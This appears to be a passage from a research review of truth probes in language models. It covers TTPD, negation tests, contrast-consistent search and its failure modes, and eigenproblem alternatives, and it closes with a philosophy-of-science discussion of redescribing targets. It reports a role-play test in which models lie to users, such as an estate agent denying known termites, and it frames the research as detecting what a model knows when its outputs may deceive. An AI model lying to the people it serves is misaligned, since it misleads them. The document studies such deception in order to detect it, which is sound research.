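The two-dimensional subspace captures the largest shared part of the structure, but not all of it. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false city statements, which suggests that some topics have their own truth-related features. A probe trained on "and" statements also still transferred to "or" statements, so at least some further structure is shared, though it added little to accuracy.

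### A classifier built on the general direction

Subtracting μ_i is easy when a researcher has a whole set of similar statements, but a single new statement has no set to average. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), deals with this in four steps:

1. It estimates t_G from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. It uses logistic regression to find a polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative statements whether they are true or false. (This is different from t_P, which also depends on truth.)
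3. It reduces each activation to two numbers, its projections onto these directions. It multiplies the first by the square root of the number of tokens, because projections onto t_G shrink in longer statements.
4. It fits another logistic regression to the two numbers, which lets the cut-off for "true" depend on polarity.

They compared TTPD with ordinary logistic regression and CCS, the method that needs no truth labels.

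| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On new topics, logistic regression did as well as TTPD. Both had trained on a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements, so the training data, not the new method, solved the problem with negation. Bao and colleagues later found that TTPD's outputs on a yes/no question test closely resembled those of a mass-mean probe, as the formula for t_G suggests.

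TTPD has a clear advantage in the role-play test. The test used 26 scenarios, each in one version that gave the model a reason to lie and one that didn't. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and it tells the buyer, "Oh, no, I don't know of any bug issues with the property." The model wrote 208 replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand. The accuracies cover only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, so they exclude half of the replies, including the ambiguous ones. TTPD may do better because it uses only two numbers, which leaves less room to fit quirks of the training statements.

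### Which models pass the negation test

Bao and colleagues suggest that weaker models don't represent truth in the same way for affirmative and negated statements, and they dispute that the failure lies in the probes. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics in both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models.

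Success again means only an AUROC above 0.5, which in Bürger and colleagues' equation means that t_G was longer than t_P at the layer tested. A newer paper, *Social Priors*, supports the trend. It fitted a t_G direction in Qwen3-32B that had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements.

A model that fails this test may still have a general truth direction. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a direction that separates true from false city statements, both affirmative and negated, in Llama-2-7B, the model that failed the test on every topic. They used layer 16, while Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13. The later layer may have helped, but so may using negated statements to find the direction.

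Too small a model or too early a layer doesn't easily explain the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed three of the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the model in which Marks and Tegmark saw the directions align. However, LLaMA 30B belongs to an older generation, and Levinstein and Herrmann took activations over the last word instead of the full stop. The last layers may also be too specialized in predicting the next word. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

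*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a strong reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated facts. Halfway through the model, the affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so t_P was still longer than t_G.

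The same paper argues that the number of dimensions truth takes up depends on which facts a model can reproduce. Its evidence comes only from affirmative statements, so the extra dimensions are not t_P. On common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B can reproduce, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and a full linear probe had 0.989, a gap of 0.051. On more obscure facts, of which the model could produce only 32 percent, the AUROCs were 0.792 and 0.854, and the gap was only slightly larger at 0.062. It rose to 0.203 when the obscure facts were mixed with questions about common misconceptions, so variety in the data seems to matter more than whether the model can reproduce the facts.

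A comparison of 14 small models gives the knowledge claim mixed support. The paper reports that the gap shrinks as knowledge grows within a family of models, but some of its results are exceptions. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b produced slightly fewer of the facts than the base version (34 percent against 36 percent), yet its gap was much smaller (0.007 against 0.098). The larger of two Granite models produced more of the facts than the smaller one, but its gap was slightly larger.

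### What the second direction represents

In the equation, t_P is multiplied by τp, which is +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, regardless of what the sentence says about them. So τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". This is a simpler description of t_P than the name "polarity-sensitive truth direction", which makes it sound like a kind of truth.

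Schouten and Bloem reached this description from the data. For each city, they used four sentences that affirmed or denied that it was in the right or the wrong country. Adding the four activations cancels any feature that is positive in two of the sentences and equally negative in the other two, but keeps features common to all four, such as which city it is. So they searched for directions along which the individual activations vary a lot and the sums vary little. The first direction separates true from false statements. The second separates sentences by whether the claim without "not" is true, and the third by whether they contain "not". The method always produces directions at right angles, so the angles are not a finding, but it doesn't guarantee that the directions will match these three properties so clearly.

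Number comparisons also fit this description of t_P. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements of the form "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along t_G but not along t_P. They infer that the model treats comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated, even though they are grammatically affirmative. If t_P represents association, this exception is unnecessary, because fifty-one is no more closely associated with sixty-two than with forty-two.

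In small models, association can be the more prominent of the two. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* took pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and found the main direction in which the members of a pair differ. This direction was almost the same as t_P (cosine similarity 0.959) and had little in common with t_G (0.157).

Laubrock found signs that association can affect a model's answers too. The experiment asked base models, which are trained to predict text but not on example dialogues, whether statements were true. In OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about places tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16 (converted from a related measure, d′). Apertus's own answers to the negated statements were also inverted, at about 0.27, although it judged the affirmative statements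 almost perfectly. OLMo's answers were better than chance but poor, at about 0.71. Laubrock did not check whether the answers followed the probe's direction on individual statements.

Training on example dialogues largely corrected both models' answers, and the probes' AUROCs rose to about 0.69 and 0.98. In OLMo, copying the trained model's layer 12 activations for the statement into the base model closed 82 percent of the gap between the base and trained models' answers. So the training changed how OLMo represents a negated statement, not just how it answers. In Apertus, most of the change was in the activations after the statement. Two other base models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, judged the negated statements perfectly without this training.

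### A better localization, or a different target?

One reading of these results is that researchers were looking for the right thing, but the first probes found a slightly wrong direction that mixed t_G with something else, and more varied training data removed the mixture. The other reading is that the first probes partly tracked association between subject and predicate, so it was wrong to say they measured truth. Both readings can be true of the first probes, because a direction trained on affirmative statements is the sum of t_G and t_P. The share of each depends on the model and the layer, and where t_P is longer, association describes the direction better than truth does. The more important question is whether t_G itself is anything beyond association.

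If activations recorded only whether the city is in the named country and whether the sentence contains "not", each as ±1 on its own axis, the four kinds of sentence would form a square. The true ones, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan", would be at opposite corners, and so would the false ones. No straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, so no linear probe could classify all four correctly. Probes along t_G do classify all four correctly, even on topics they were not trained on, so the activations must contain a further feature that combines the claim with the negation.

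This argument needs probes that work on both affirmative and negated statements. Laubrock also reports that probes for negated statements were perfect in all six base models, and infers that the combination was available in each model. But among negated statements alone, truth is the reverse of association, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting association and inverting it.

It is less certain that models use t_G when they judge negated statements. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed the model's verdicts on affirmative statements about Spanish translations, where making a statement "more true" would have the same effect as making its two words "more associated". Laubrock intervened on negated statements by shifting activations at the position where the model answers. In the two dialogue-trained models, shifting activations along the direction that separates true from false negated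 statements moved the answers the expected way, and did so more than control directions. It had no clear effect in the base versions. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check rather than an independent test, because in the dialogue-trained models this direction was almost identical to the one that determines the answer.

Even if models do use t_G, the negation tests rule out only targets that fail to reverse when "not" reverses a statement's truth. Association doesn't reverse, and statement-likelihood often doesn't either, since LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Consensus does reverse, because nearly everyone who accepts that Paris is in France also rejects the claim that it is not. A probe that tracked consensus would therefore do as well on these negated statements as one that tracked truth.

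## Why unsupervised search does not single out truth

People write the labels that truth probes learn from, so a probe can inherit their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without labels. They worried that a model trained to imitate people would repeat common mistakes, and that a model trained to earn high ratings would make mistakes the raters couldn't detect. Such a model might still compute what is true, because truth is useful for many tasks, and its logical structure might be enough to find it. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a model to follow this rule.

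### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with yes/no questions that aren't labeled with the correct answers. Burns and colleagues turn each question into a contrast pair by answering it both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). They run both texts through the model and save the activation at the last token of each.

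The two activations should differ mainly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. If ending in "Yes" adds (0, 3) to every activation and ending in "No" adds (0, −3), this normalization removes both.

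A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, and the confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero. If the probe outputs 0.9 for x⁺ and 0.2 for x⁻, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. A probe that gave every text 0.5 would have a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25, while giving every text 0 would make these losses 1 and 0. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and answers "Yes" if the average is above 0.5. In the example, the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

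These losses are the same for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.1 and 0.9, so CCS sorts the texts into two groups without identifying the true group. Burns and colleagues compared both possibilities with the correct answers and kept the better one, so a CCS probe's accuracy on a test set cannot fall below 50 percent. They also describe a way to choose without labels, which they did not use in their evaluation. If two statements are in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the group CCS puts it in is the false one.

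CCS also depends on the balance of correct answers. Burns and colleagues trained it on datasets with equal numbers of each answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that it can fail without this balance. One possible explanation is normalization. Suppose truth adds 2 to an activation and falsehood subtracts 2. If 90 percent of the "Yes" texts are true, their average is 1.6, and subtracting it leaves the true ones at only 0.4. Likewise, the false "No" texts move to −0.4, so for nine questions in ten the gap between true and false shrinks from 4 to 0.8. Balancing the data beforehand requires knowing at least roughly how many answers are "Yes".

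The probe's outputs are not degrees of belief either. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 for a statement and its negation have a lower loss than 0.6 and 0.4, however uncertain the model is. At best, CCS could recover which statements a model accepts.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, using ten datasets that covered movie reviews, news topics, story endings and general questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7 percent. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews did about as well across the datasets as probes trained on each one, which suggested that it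 had found something general.

The more important claim was that CCS could recover what a model knows even when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as one placing the 1992 Olympics on the moon. For the model UnifiedQA, this cut answer accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But most of the other models were unaffected, and putting correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. So the unusual text may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy without causing it to imitate falsehoods.

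Burns and colleagues also designed a test to make the model's output uninformative. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and put "positive" or "negative" before an Amazon review instead of after it. CCS was 93.7 percent accurate using activations over the final token, while the model's output there was 71.6 percent accurate. So CCS can extract information that isn't easily available from the output. The test doesn't show that this information is the model's view of what is true, because "true" here means only that the word matches the tone of the review.

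### Any yes/no feature can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rule CCS relies on is far less selective than Burns and colleagues hoped. Let h be any feature that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. It could be whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Now take a probe with

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

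The proof has three steps:

1. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
2. Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the smaller of them is 0, and the confidence loss is 0.
3. The average used to answer the question is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe's answer to every question is simply h.

A probe can give wrong answers and still have a loss of zero, the lowest possible because both losses are squares. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions an animal. For "Are cats reptiles?", its consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and its confidence loss is 0² = 0, but its answer, "Yes", is wrong. A probe with outputs of 0.1 and 0.8 would answer correctly, but its total loss would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

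Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem shows that any probe, perfect or not, can be changed to give any other set of yes/no answers with exactly the same loss. The change replaces both outputs for a pair with one minus themselves wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. The theorem uses a corrected confidence loss, which also counts outputs near 1 as confident. The original loss is biased toward low outputs for no good reason. For example, among probes that give every text the same probability, this loss is lower at 0.4 than at 0.5.

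Farquhar and colleagues caution that the theorems prove only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe may not be able to express them, and training may not find them. A linear probe has a lot of freedom on its training questions because probing datasets often contain fewer texts than an activation has numbers, as Schouten and Bloem note. But it could not reproduce coin tosses on new questions, because the model's activations contain no information about the tosses. So the theorems show that a low loss is not evidence of truth, but they do not establish which of the features represented in a model CCS will find.

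### What the probes found instead

To answer that, Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with altered ones. Besides CCS, they tested principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering on the differences between the two activations in each pair. They used three models and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. The results below are for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, unless another model is named.

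Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews, each followed by a sentence calling it positive or negative, and added "Banana" to half of the pairs and "Shed" to the other half. The unsupervised methods identified the reviews' sentiment well with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50 percent with the added words. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100 percent accuracy.

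This result is surprising because both texts in a pair end in the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would therefore give them the same output and have a high consistency loss. A low loss requires a feature that combines the added word with the label, for example one that is above zero for "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and below zero for the other two combinations. As in the earlier argument about negation, the combinations that share a sign are opposite corners of a square, so a linear probe cannot build this feature from separate features for the label and the added word. Chinchilla's activations must already contain something close to the combined feature, although it has no obvious use. Normalization doesn't remove it, because it averages to zero among both the "positive" and the "negative" texts.

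The effect varied by task and model. When the task was to classify texts by topic, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right answers. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words.

Next, Farquhar and colleagues introduced a character called Alice, an expert on movie reviews, and added that "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." They followed each review with Alice's opinion, chosen at random, and then with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. In T5-FLAN-XXL, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

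It is tempting to conclude that the probes read Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that fits equally well. The probe may only detect whether the same word appears twice:

| Alice's opinion | Final word | Same word? | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | 1 |
| positive | negative | no | 0 |
| negative | positive | no | 0 |
| negative | negative | yes | 1 |

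Each pair of outputs sums to one, and the probe's answer is always Alice's opinion. A word-matching feature would therefore have zero loss and appear to detect Alice's opinion perfectly.

The next result is harder to explain by word matching, because Alice's opinion on the text in question is only implied. The task was to choose between two topics for a short text. The altered prompt included three worked examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was "company", and it attributed this exception to her dislike of capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, while getting the other topics mostly right. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means usually gave the real topic, and in T5-FLAN-XXL the altered prompt made little difference.

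Because of how their prompts are worded, the two Alice experiments are weaker evidence than the random-word experiment that the search fails to find truth. The topic prompt ends with a report of what Alice says. If Alice always avoids "company", a report that she chose the other topic is probably true, so a probe that tracked the truth of that sentence would count as wrong. Similarly, if everyone copies Alice's answers about movies, "I think it is positive" may be a true report of the speaker's opinion even when the review is hostile.

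The last of these tests used natural changes in wording rather than a planted distraction. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were true or false. In one model, accuracy was poor with a plain prompt and improved when they added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a professor. In the other two models, the prompts made a less systematic difference. They argue that the wording shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. But Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model is actively evaluating whether the text is true, and such an instruction could make it do so. Either way, the result is a practical problem because someone without labels can't tell which prompt works best.

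In these failures, the models represented the right answer along with other features, but the unsupervised search failed to choose it. Logistic regression with labels could find it and worked well throughout. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, a plot of the activations shows the reviews' sentiment as a smaller division alongside the larger one between the two words.

### Probes that detected "not"

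Levinstein and Herrmann had already seen CCS fail without any planted distraction. They trained it on LLaMA 30B using simple facts paired with their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The losses were low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent.

In two of the three layers with reported figures, the probes distinguished affirmative statements from negated ones. Their average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones at the last layer, and 0.990 and 0.012 at another late layer. A probe that gives every affirmative statement 1 and every negated statement 0 is the theorem's probe with h equal to 1 for every question. It has zero loss, but it is right about half the time because about half of the affirmative statements are true. In the third layer, the probes achieved a low loss in some other way that had no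 more to do with truth.

Normalization should have prevented this, because it gives both kinds of statement the same average activation and therefore the same average score from a linear probe before the logistic function. But the figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can detect other differences between the groups, such as how widely their activations spread. This may partly explain the failure. Schouten and Bloem trained linear CCS probes on Llama-2-7B and got 99 percent accuracy for cities and Spanish translations, so the method can work on simple facts.

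### Do contrast pairs do most of the work?

Farquhar and colleagues' last experiment compared the predictions of CCS and PCA. If two methods are each 80 percent accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions. In every comparison, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. That alone is weak evidence that they find the same feature, because two methods that both track truth could also fail on the same hard questions. But the original results also suggest that the methods are similar, since Burns and colleagues' version of PCA was 70.1 percent accurate on average, against 71.2 percent for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit the researcher Scott Emmons with concluding that contrast pairs account for much of CCS's performance and that the consistency loss may not matter much.

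An experiment by Schouten and Bloem supports part of this. They removed each loss in turn and retrained the probes on five datasets. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy was 81 to 100 percent, close to that of full CCS. With only the consistency loss, it was 60 to 70 percent. Accuracy was lower with the consistency loss alone because a direction along which activations hardly vary gives every text a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair always sum to about one. The confidence loss favours directions with more variation.

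However, PCA on contrast pairs does not ignore consistency, as Farquhar and colleagues assume. Let a and b be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. PCA looks for the direction in which their difference varies most, and

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The last term is large when a high score for one text goes with a low score for the other, which also lowers the consistency loss. The first two terms are large when scores are spread out, which resembles confidence. So contrast pairs build most of the CCS objective into the data, and a method that looks quite different searches for much the same thing.

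The first two terms can also lead PCA to pick a feature other than truth. Suppose truth gives the texts in each pair scores of 1 and −1. Then both variances are 1, the covariance is −1, and the difference has a variance of 4. If an irrelevant feature has a variance of 10 in each text and a covariance of 0 between them, its difference has a variance of 20, and PCA picks that feature instead.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

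Schouten and Bloem's main alternative to CCS keeps only the last term. It looks for directions in which the two texts in a pair have large scores with opposite signs. If X⁺ and X⁻ are tables with the normalized activations of the two kinds of text, one row per pair, the directions n are solutions of

(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)n = λn

This is an eigenproblem, a standard type of equation that a computer can solve directly, without a random starting point. Each solution is a direction n and its eigenvalue, the number λ. For a direction of length one, λ is twice the sum of a × b over all pairs, so the most strongly opposed direction has the most negative λ. In the example above, truth contributes −1 to this sum for every pair, while the irrelevant feature's contributions cancel out.

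Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on Llama-2-7B, using activations over either the answer word or the full stop after it. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Dataset | Position | CCS (median) | PCA | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | answer | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | full stop | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | answer | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews | full stop | 93 | 53 | 93 |
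| Number comparisons | answer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number comparisons | full stop | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| COPA | answer | 55 | 54 | 53 |

PCA matches CCS on activations taken at the answer word, where Burns and colleagues usually took theirs. At the full stop, PCA falls to around chance on three of these datasets, although truth was still recoverable, since PCA's second component was 97 percent accurate on the cities. Emmons's point therefore holds for the original experiments but not everywhere, and "CCS finds the most prominent feature" is slightly too simple, because CCS found truth in cases where another direction varied more but did not consistently put the two texts in a pair on opposite sides.

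The eigenvalues also provide a check on the data. If one is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably differ in a single feature that the model represents, but if several are similar in size, the pairs differ in more than one way. Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were closer in size for the datasets on which CCS was unreliable.

COPA, one of the datasets Burns and colleagues used, shows what can go wrong. Each question asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. The leading direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, such as guests going hungry and guests being gracious. The second direction picked the right answer 70 percent of the time, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS probes. Here sentiment did to truth what "Banana" and "Shed" had done in Chinchilla, except that nobody had planted it. (The same method produced the separate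 directions for truth and negation described earlier.)

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the same weakness. CCS assumes that knowledge is the most salient feature left after normalization removes the difference between "Yes" and "No". The paper proposes grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, which Schouten and Bloem note improved accuracy in various settings. This method can remove a distracting feature that divides the data into clusters, but it gives no reason to think that whatever remains is truth.

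### What consistency can and cannot identify

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even perfect coherence would not single out truth, because the laws of probability cannot separate it from alternatives such as "true and commonly believed". The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" always add up to one. The same holds if any other property replaces common belief.

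As a point about probability this is correct, but CCS applies a slightly different test. It does not compare a property with its logical complement. It applies the same probe to a statement and to its negation. For a true statement that most people reject, this makes a difference:

| Property the probe tracks | Output for the statement | Output for its negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 |
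| Commonly believed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| True and commonly believed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True or commonly believed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

CCS would penalize the two mixed properties on statements like this one. It would not penalize common belief, which Levinstein and Herrmann also list, as long as most people believe either the statement or its negation. If the training data contains only statements on which truth and common belief agree, all four properties assign 1 to every true statement and 0 to its negation, so CCS cannot distinguish them.

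A consistency test can therefore rule out features that the two texts in a pair share, such as their topic, and properties that hold for both a statement and its negation, or for neither. It cannot distinguish among features that reverse within each pair, such as truth, common belief, a character's opinion and whether two words match.

Newer methods add requirements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a procedure that first labels a dataset with the model's own answers. It then repeatedly retrains the model on some of the labels, uses it to relabel the rest and resolves contradictions. The final labels have to be consistent and predictable from one another. Labels assigned by coin toss would fail this test, but a model could easily learn from examples to label texts by whether they contain "Banana" or "Shed", or by what most people think. *Three Concrete Challenges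 and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) treats this as an open problem. It warns that other features may be more salient to models than truth, including some that people cannot detect, and tests a range of methods on math problems with salient features added.

Some researchers still interpret CCS outputs as beliefs. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models and treated the outputs as the models' estimates of whether the statements were true. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores of the models that had separated the pairs well, so the probes in those models were not just responding to an extra word. But adding "not" to a slur makes it less offensive as well as less false,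 so a probe that tracked offensiveness would pass the same test.

Burns has suggested that if only a few features satisfy the consistency rule, researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few. A model can predict internet text better by representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent. Even with a short list, researchers would need questions on which the candidates give different answers and the truth is already known, so they would still need the labels that CCS was meant to avoid.

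## When a target should be redescribed

A truth probe rests on the assumption that a model keeps its assessment of a statement in a particular place. Biologists have long made similar assumptions about cells and brains. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) call the two steps decomposition, which divides a system into functions and parts, and localization, which assigns a function to a part. For truth probes, the function is judging whether a statement is true, and the part is a direction in the activations at some layer. Bechtel and Richardson treat both steps as useful but fallible, because natural systems do not always divide neatly into parts with their own functions.

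When a localization fails, researchers can keep the function and look elsewhere, for instance in a later layer. They can split the function among several parts, as Bürger and colleagues did when they replaced one truth direction with two. Or they can redescribe the function, for instance by concluding that the direction they found tracks association between two names rather than truth.

Silberstein and Chemero draw a more drastic conclusion in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, where they argue that some explanations in neuroscience involve no localization or decomposition. Researchers also sometimes have to reject the phenomenon itself. In *Rip it up and start again*, Colaço (2018) discusses memory transfer, the supposed passing of memories from trained animals to untrained ones through brain extracts. Skeptics disputed the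 evidence that it happened.

Changing the description is the riskiest of these options, because the description determines what counts as failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the phenomenon determines what belongs to its mechanism. A direction that reverses when "not" is added is the wrong one if the phenomenon is judging truth, but it may be the right one if the phenomenon is registering association. A researcher who can rename the target after each experiment never has to admit a failure. Still, some of the best work in biology involved redescribing the target.

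### From eye colors to chemical reactions

The chapter "Reconstituting the Phenomena" in *Discovering Complexity* is about one such change in genetics. George Beadle, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, described it in his prize lecture, *Genes and chemical reactions in Neurospora* (1958).

By the mid-1930s, geneticists knew of about 26 genes that affect eye color in the fruit fly. They identified each gene by the visible trait its mutation produced. Vermilion and cinnabar mutants both have bright red eyes because they lack the brown pigment of normal eyes.

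Beadle and Boris Ephrussi transplanted developing eyes from one larva into another. In a normal host, most kinds of mutant eye kept their mutant color, but vermilion and cinnabar eyes developed the normal color, as if some substance had reached them from the host. They then swapped eyes between the two mutants to find out whether both lacked the same substance.

| Transplant | Expected if both lack the same substance | Expected if they lack two independent substances | Result |
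|---|---|---|---|
| Vermilion eye in cinnabar host | vermilion | normal | normal |
| Cinnabar eye in vermilion host | cinnabar | normal | cinnabar |

Neither hypothesis fits both results. Beadle and Ephrussi proposed that there were two substances, one made from the other:

precursor → v⁺ substance → cn⁺ substance → brown pigment

The vermilion mutation blocks the first reaction and the cinnabar mutation blocks the second. A cinnabar host therefore makes v⁺ substance that it cannot use, and a vermilion eye placed in it can take up this substance and carry out the second reaction. A vermilion host makes neither v⁺ substance nor the product of the second reaction, so it cannot supply what a cinnabar eye lacks. Chemists later identified v⁺ substance as kynurenine and the second product as 3-hydroxykynurenine.

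Geneticists could now describe the vermilion gene by the reaction it controls instead of the color its mutation produces. They couldn't trace eye color to a single gene, because 26 genes affected it. But they could trace each of the two reactions to one gene, because only one of the 26 mutations blocked the first reaction and only one blocked the second.

Identifying the fly's chemicals was slow, so Beadle and Edward Tatum reversed the procedure and looked for mutations that affected reactions chemists already understood. They chose the bread mold *Neurospora*, which needs only salts, sugar and one vitamin, and makes its other vitamins and its amino acids itself. If genes control single reactions, some mutants should be unable to make one nutrient and should grow again when given it. Beadle and Tatum irradiated spores, crossed the mold, grew its offspring on an enriched medium and moved samples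 to a plain one. They prepared more than a thousand cultures before testing any, in case a run of failures discouraged them. The 299th spore needed vitamin B6 and the 1,085th needed vitamin B1. They soon had dozens of mutants, and crosses with the original strain showed that each defect came from a single gene.

Beadle said that the hypothesis that each gene directs one enzyme, a protein that drives a particular reaction, had led to the *Neurospora* experiments rather than come from their results. He also acknowledged that the physician Archibald Garrod had proposed much the same scheme decades earlier to explain a human disease, and that geneticists had mostly ignored it. Beadle and Tatum added a way to test the scheme on almost any reaction they liked. Biologists have since revised the hypothesis, because some enzymes are built from the products of several genes, but it was a great improvement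 on naming genes after eye colors.

*Reconstituting phenomena* distinguishes redescriptions that move down, to the parts of the original phenomenon, from those that move up, to something more abstract. The geneticists moved down, and so does replacing "truth" with "association between subject and predicate", since association is one ingredient of judging a simple claim. Replacing "truth" with "what the current speaker would assert" moves up, because the new description covers all speakers and includes honest, well-informed ones as a special case.

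### Does finding a second mechanism call for a new description?

Neuroscientists redescribed memory after studying a patient known as H.M. After surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides of the brain to control his epilepsy, he could no longer retain new facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded that separate mechanisms support the two abilities, and that memory is of two kinds, declarative and procedural. Philosophers call treating the two as one phenomenon a lumping error. The opposite mistake, treating one phenomenon as several, is a splitting error.

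In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) lays out the argument that two abilities are different kinds if they can be disrupted independently. The argument assumes that such abilities have distinct mechanisms, and that an instance of a natural kind has only one mechanism. Craver thinks the second assumption is false as a general rule. Either kidney can fail while the other keeps working, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering. In his view, splitting also requires a difference in what triggers the two things, what role they play or how they came about. Memory for skills and memory for facts pass this test, because people acquire skills by doing things and memories of facts by encountering facts.

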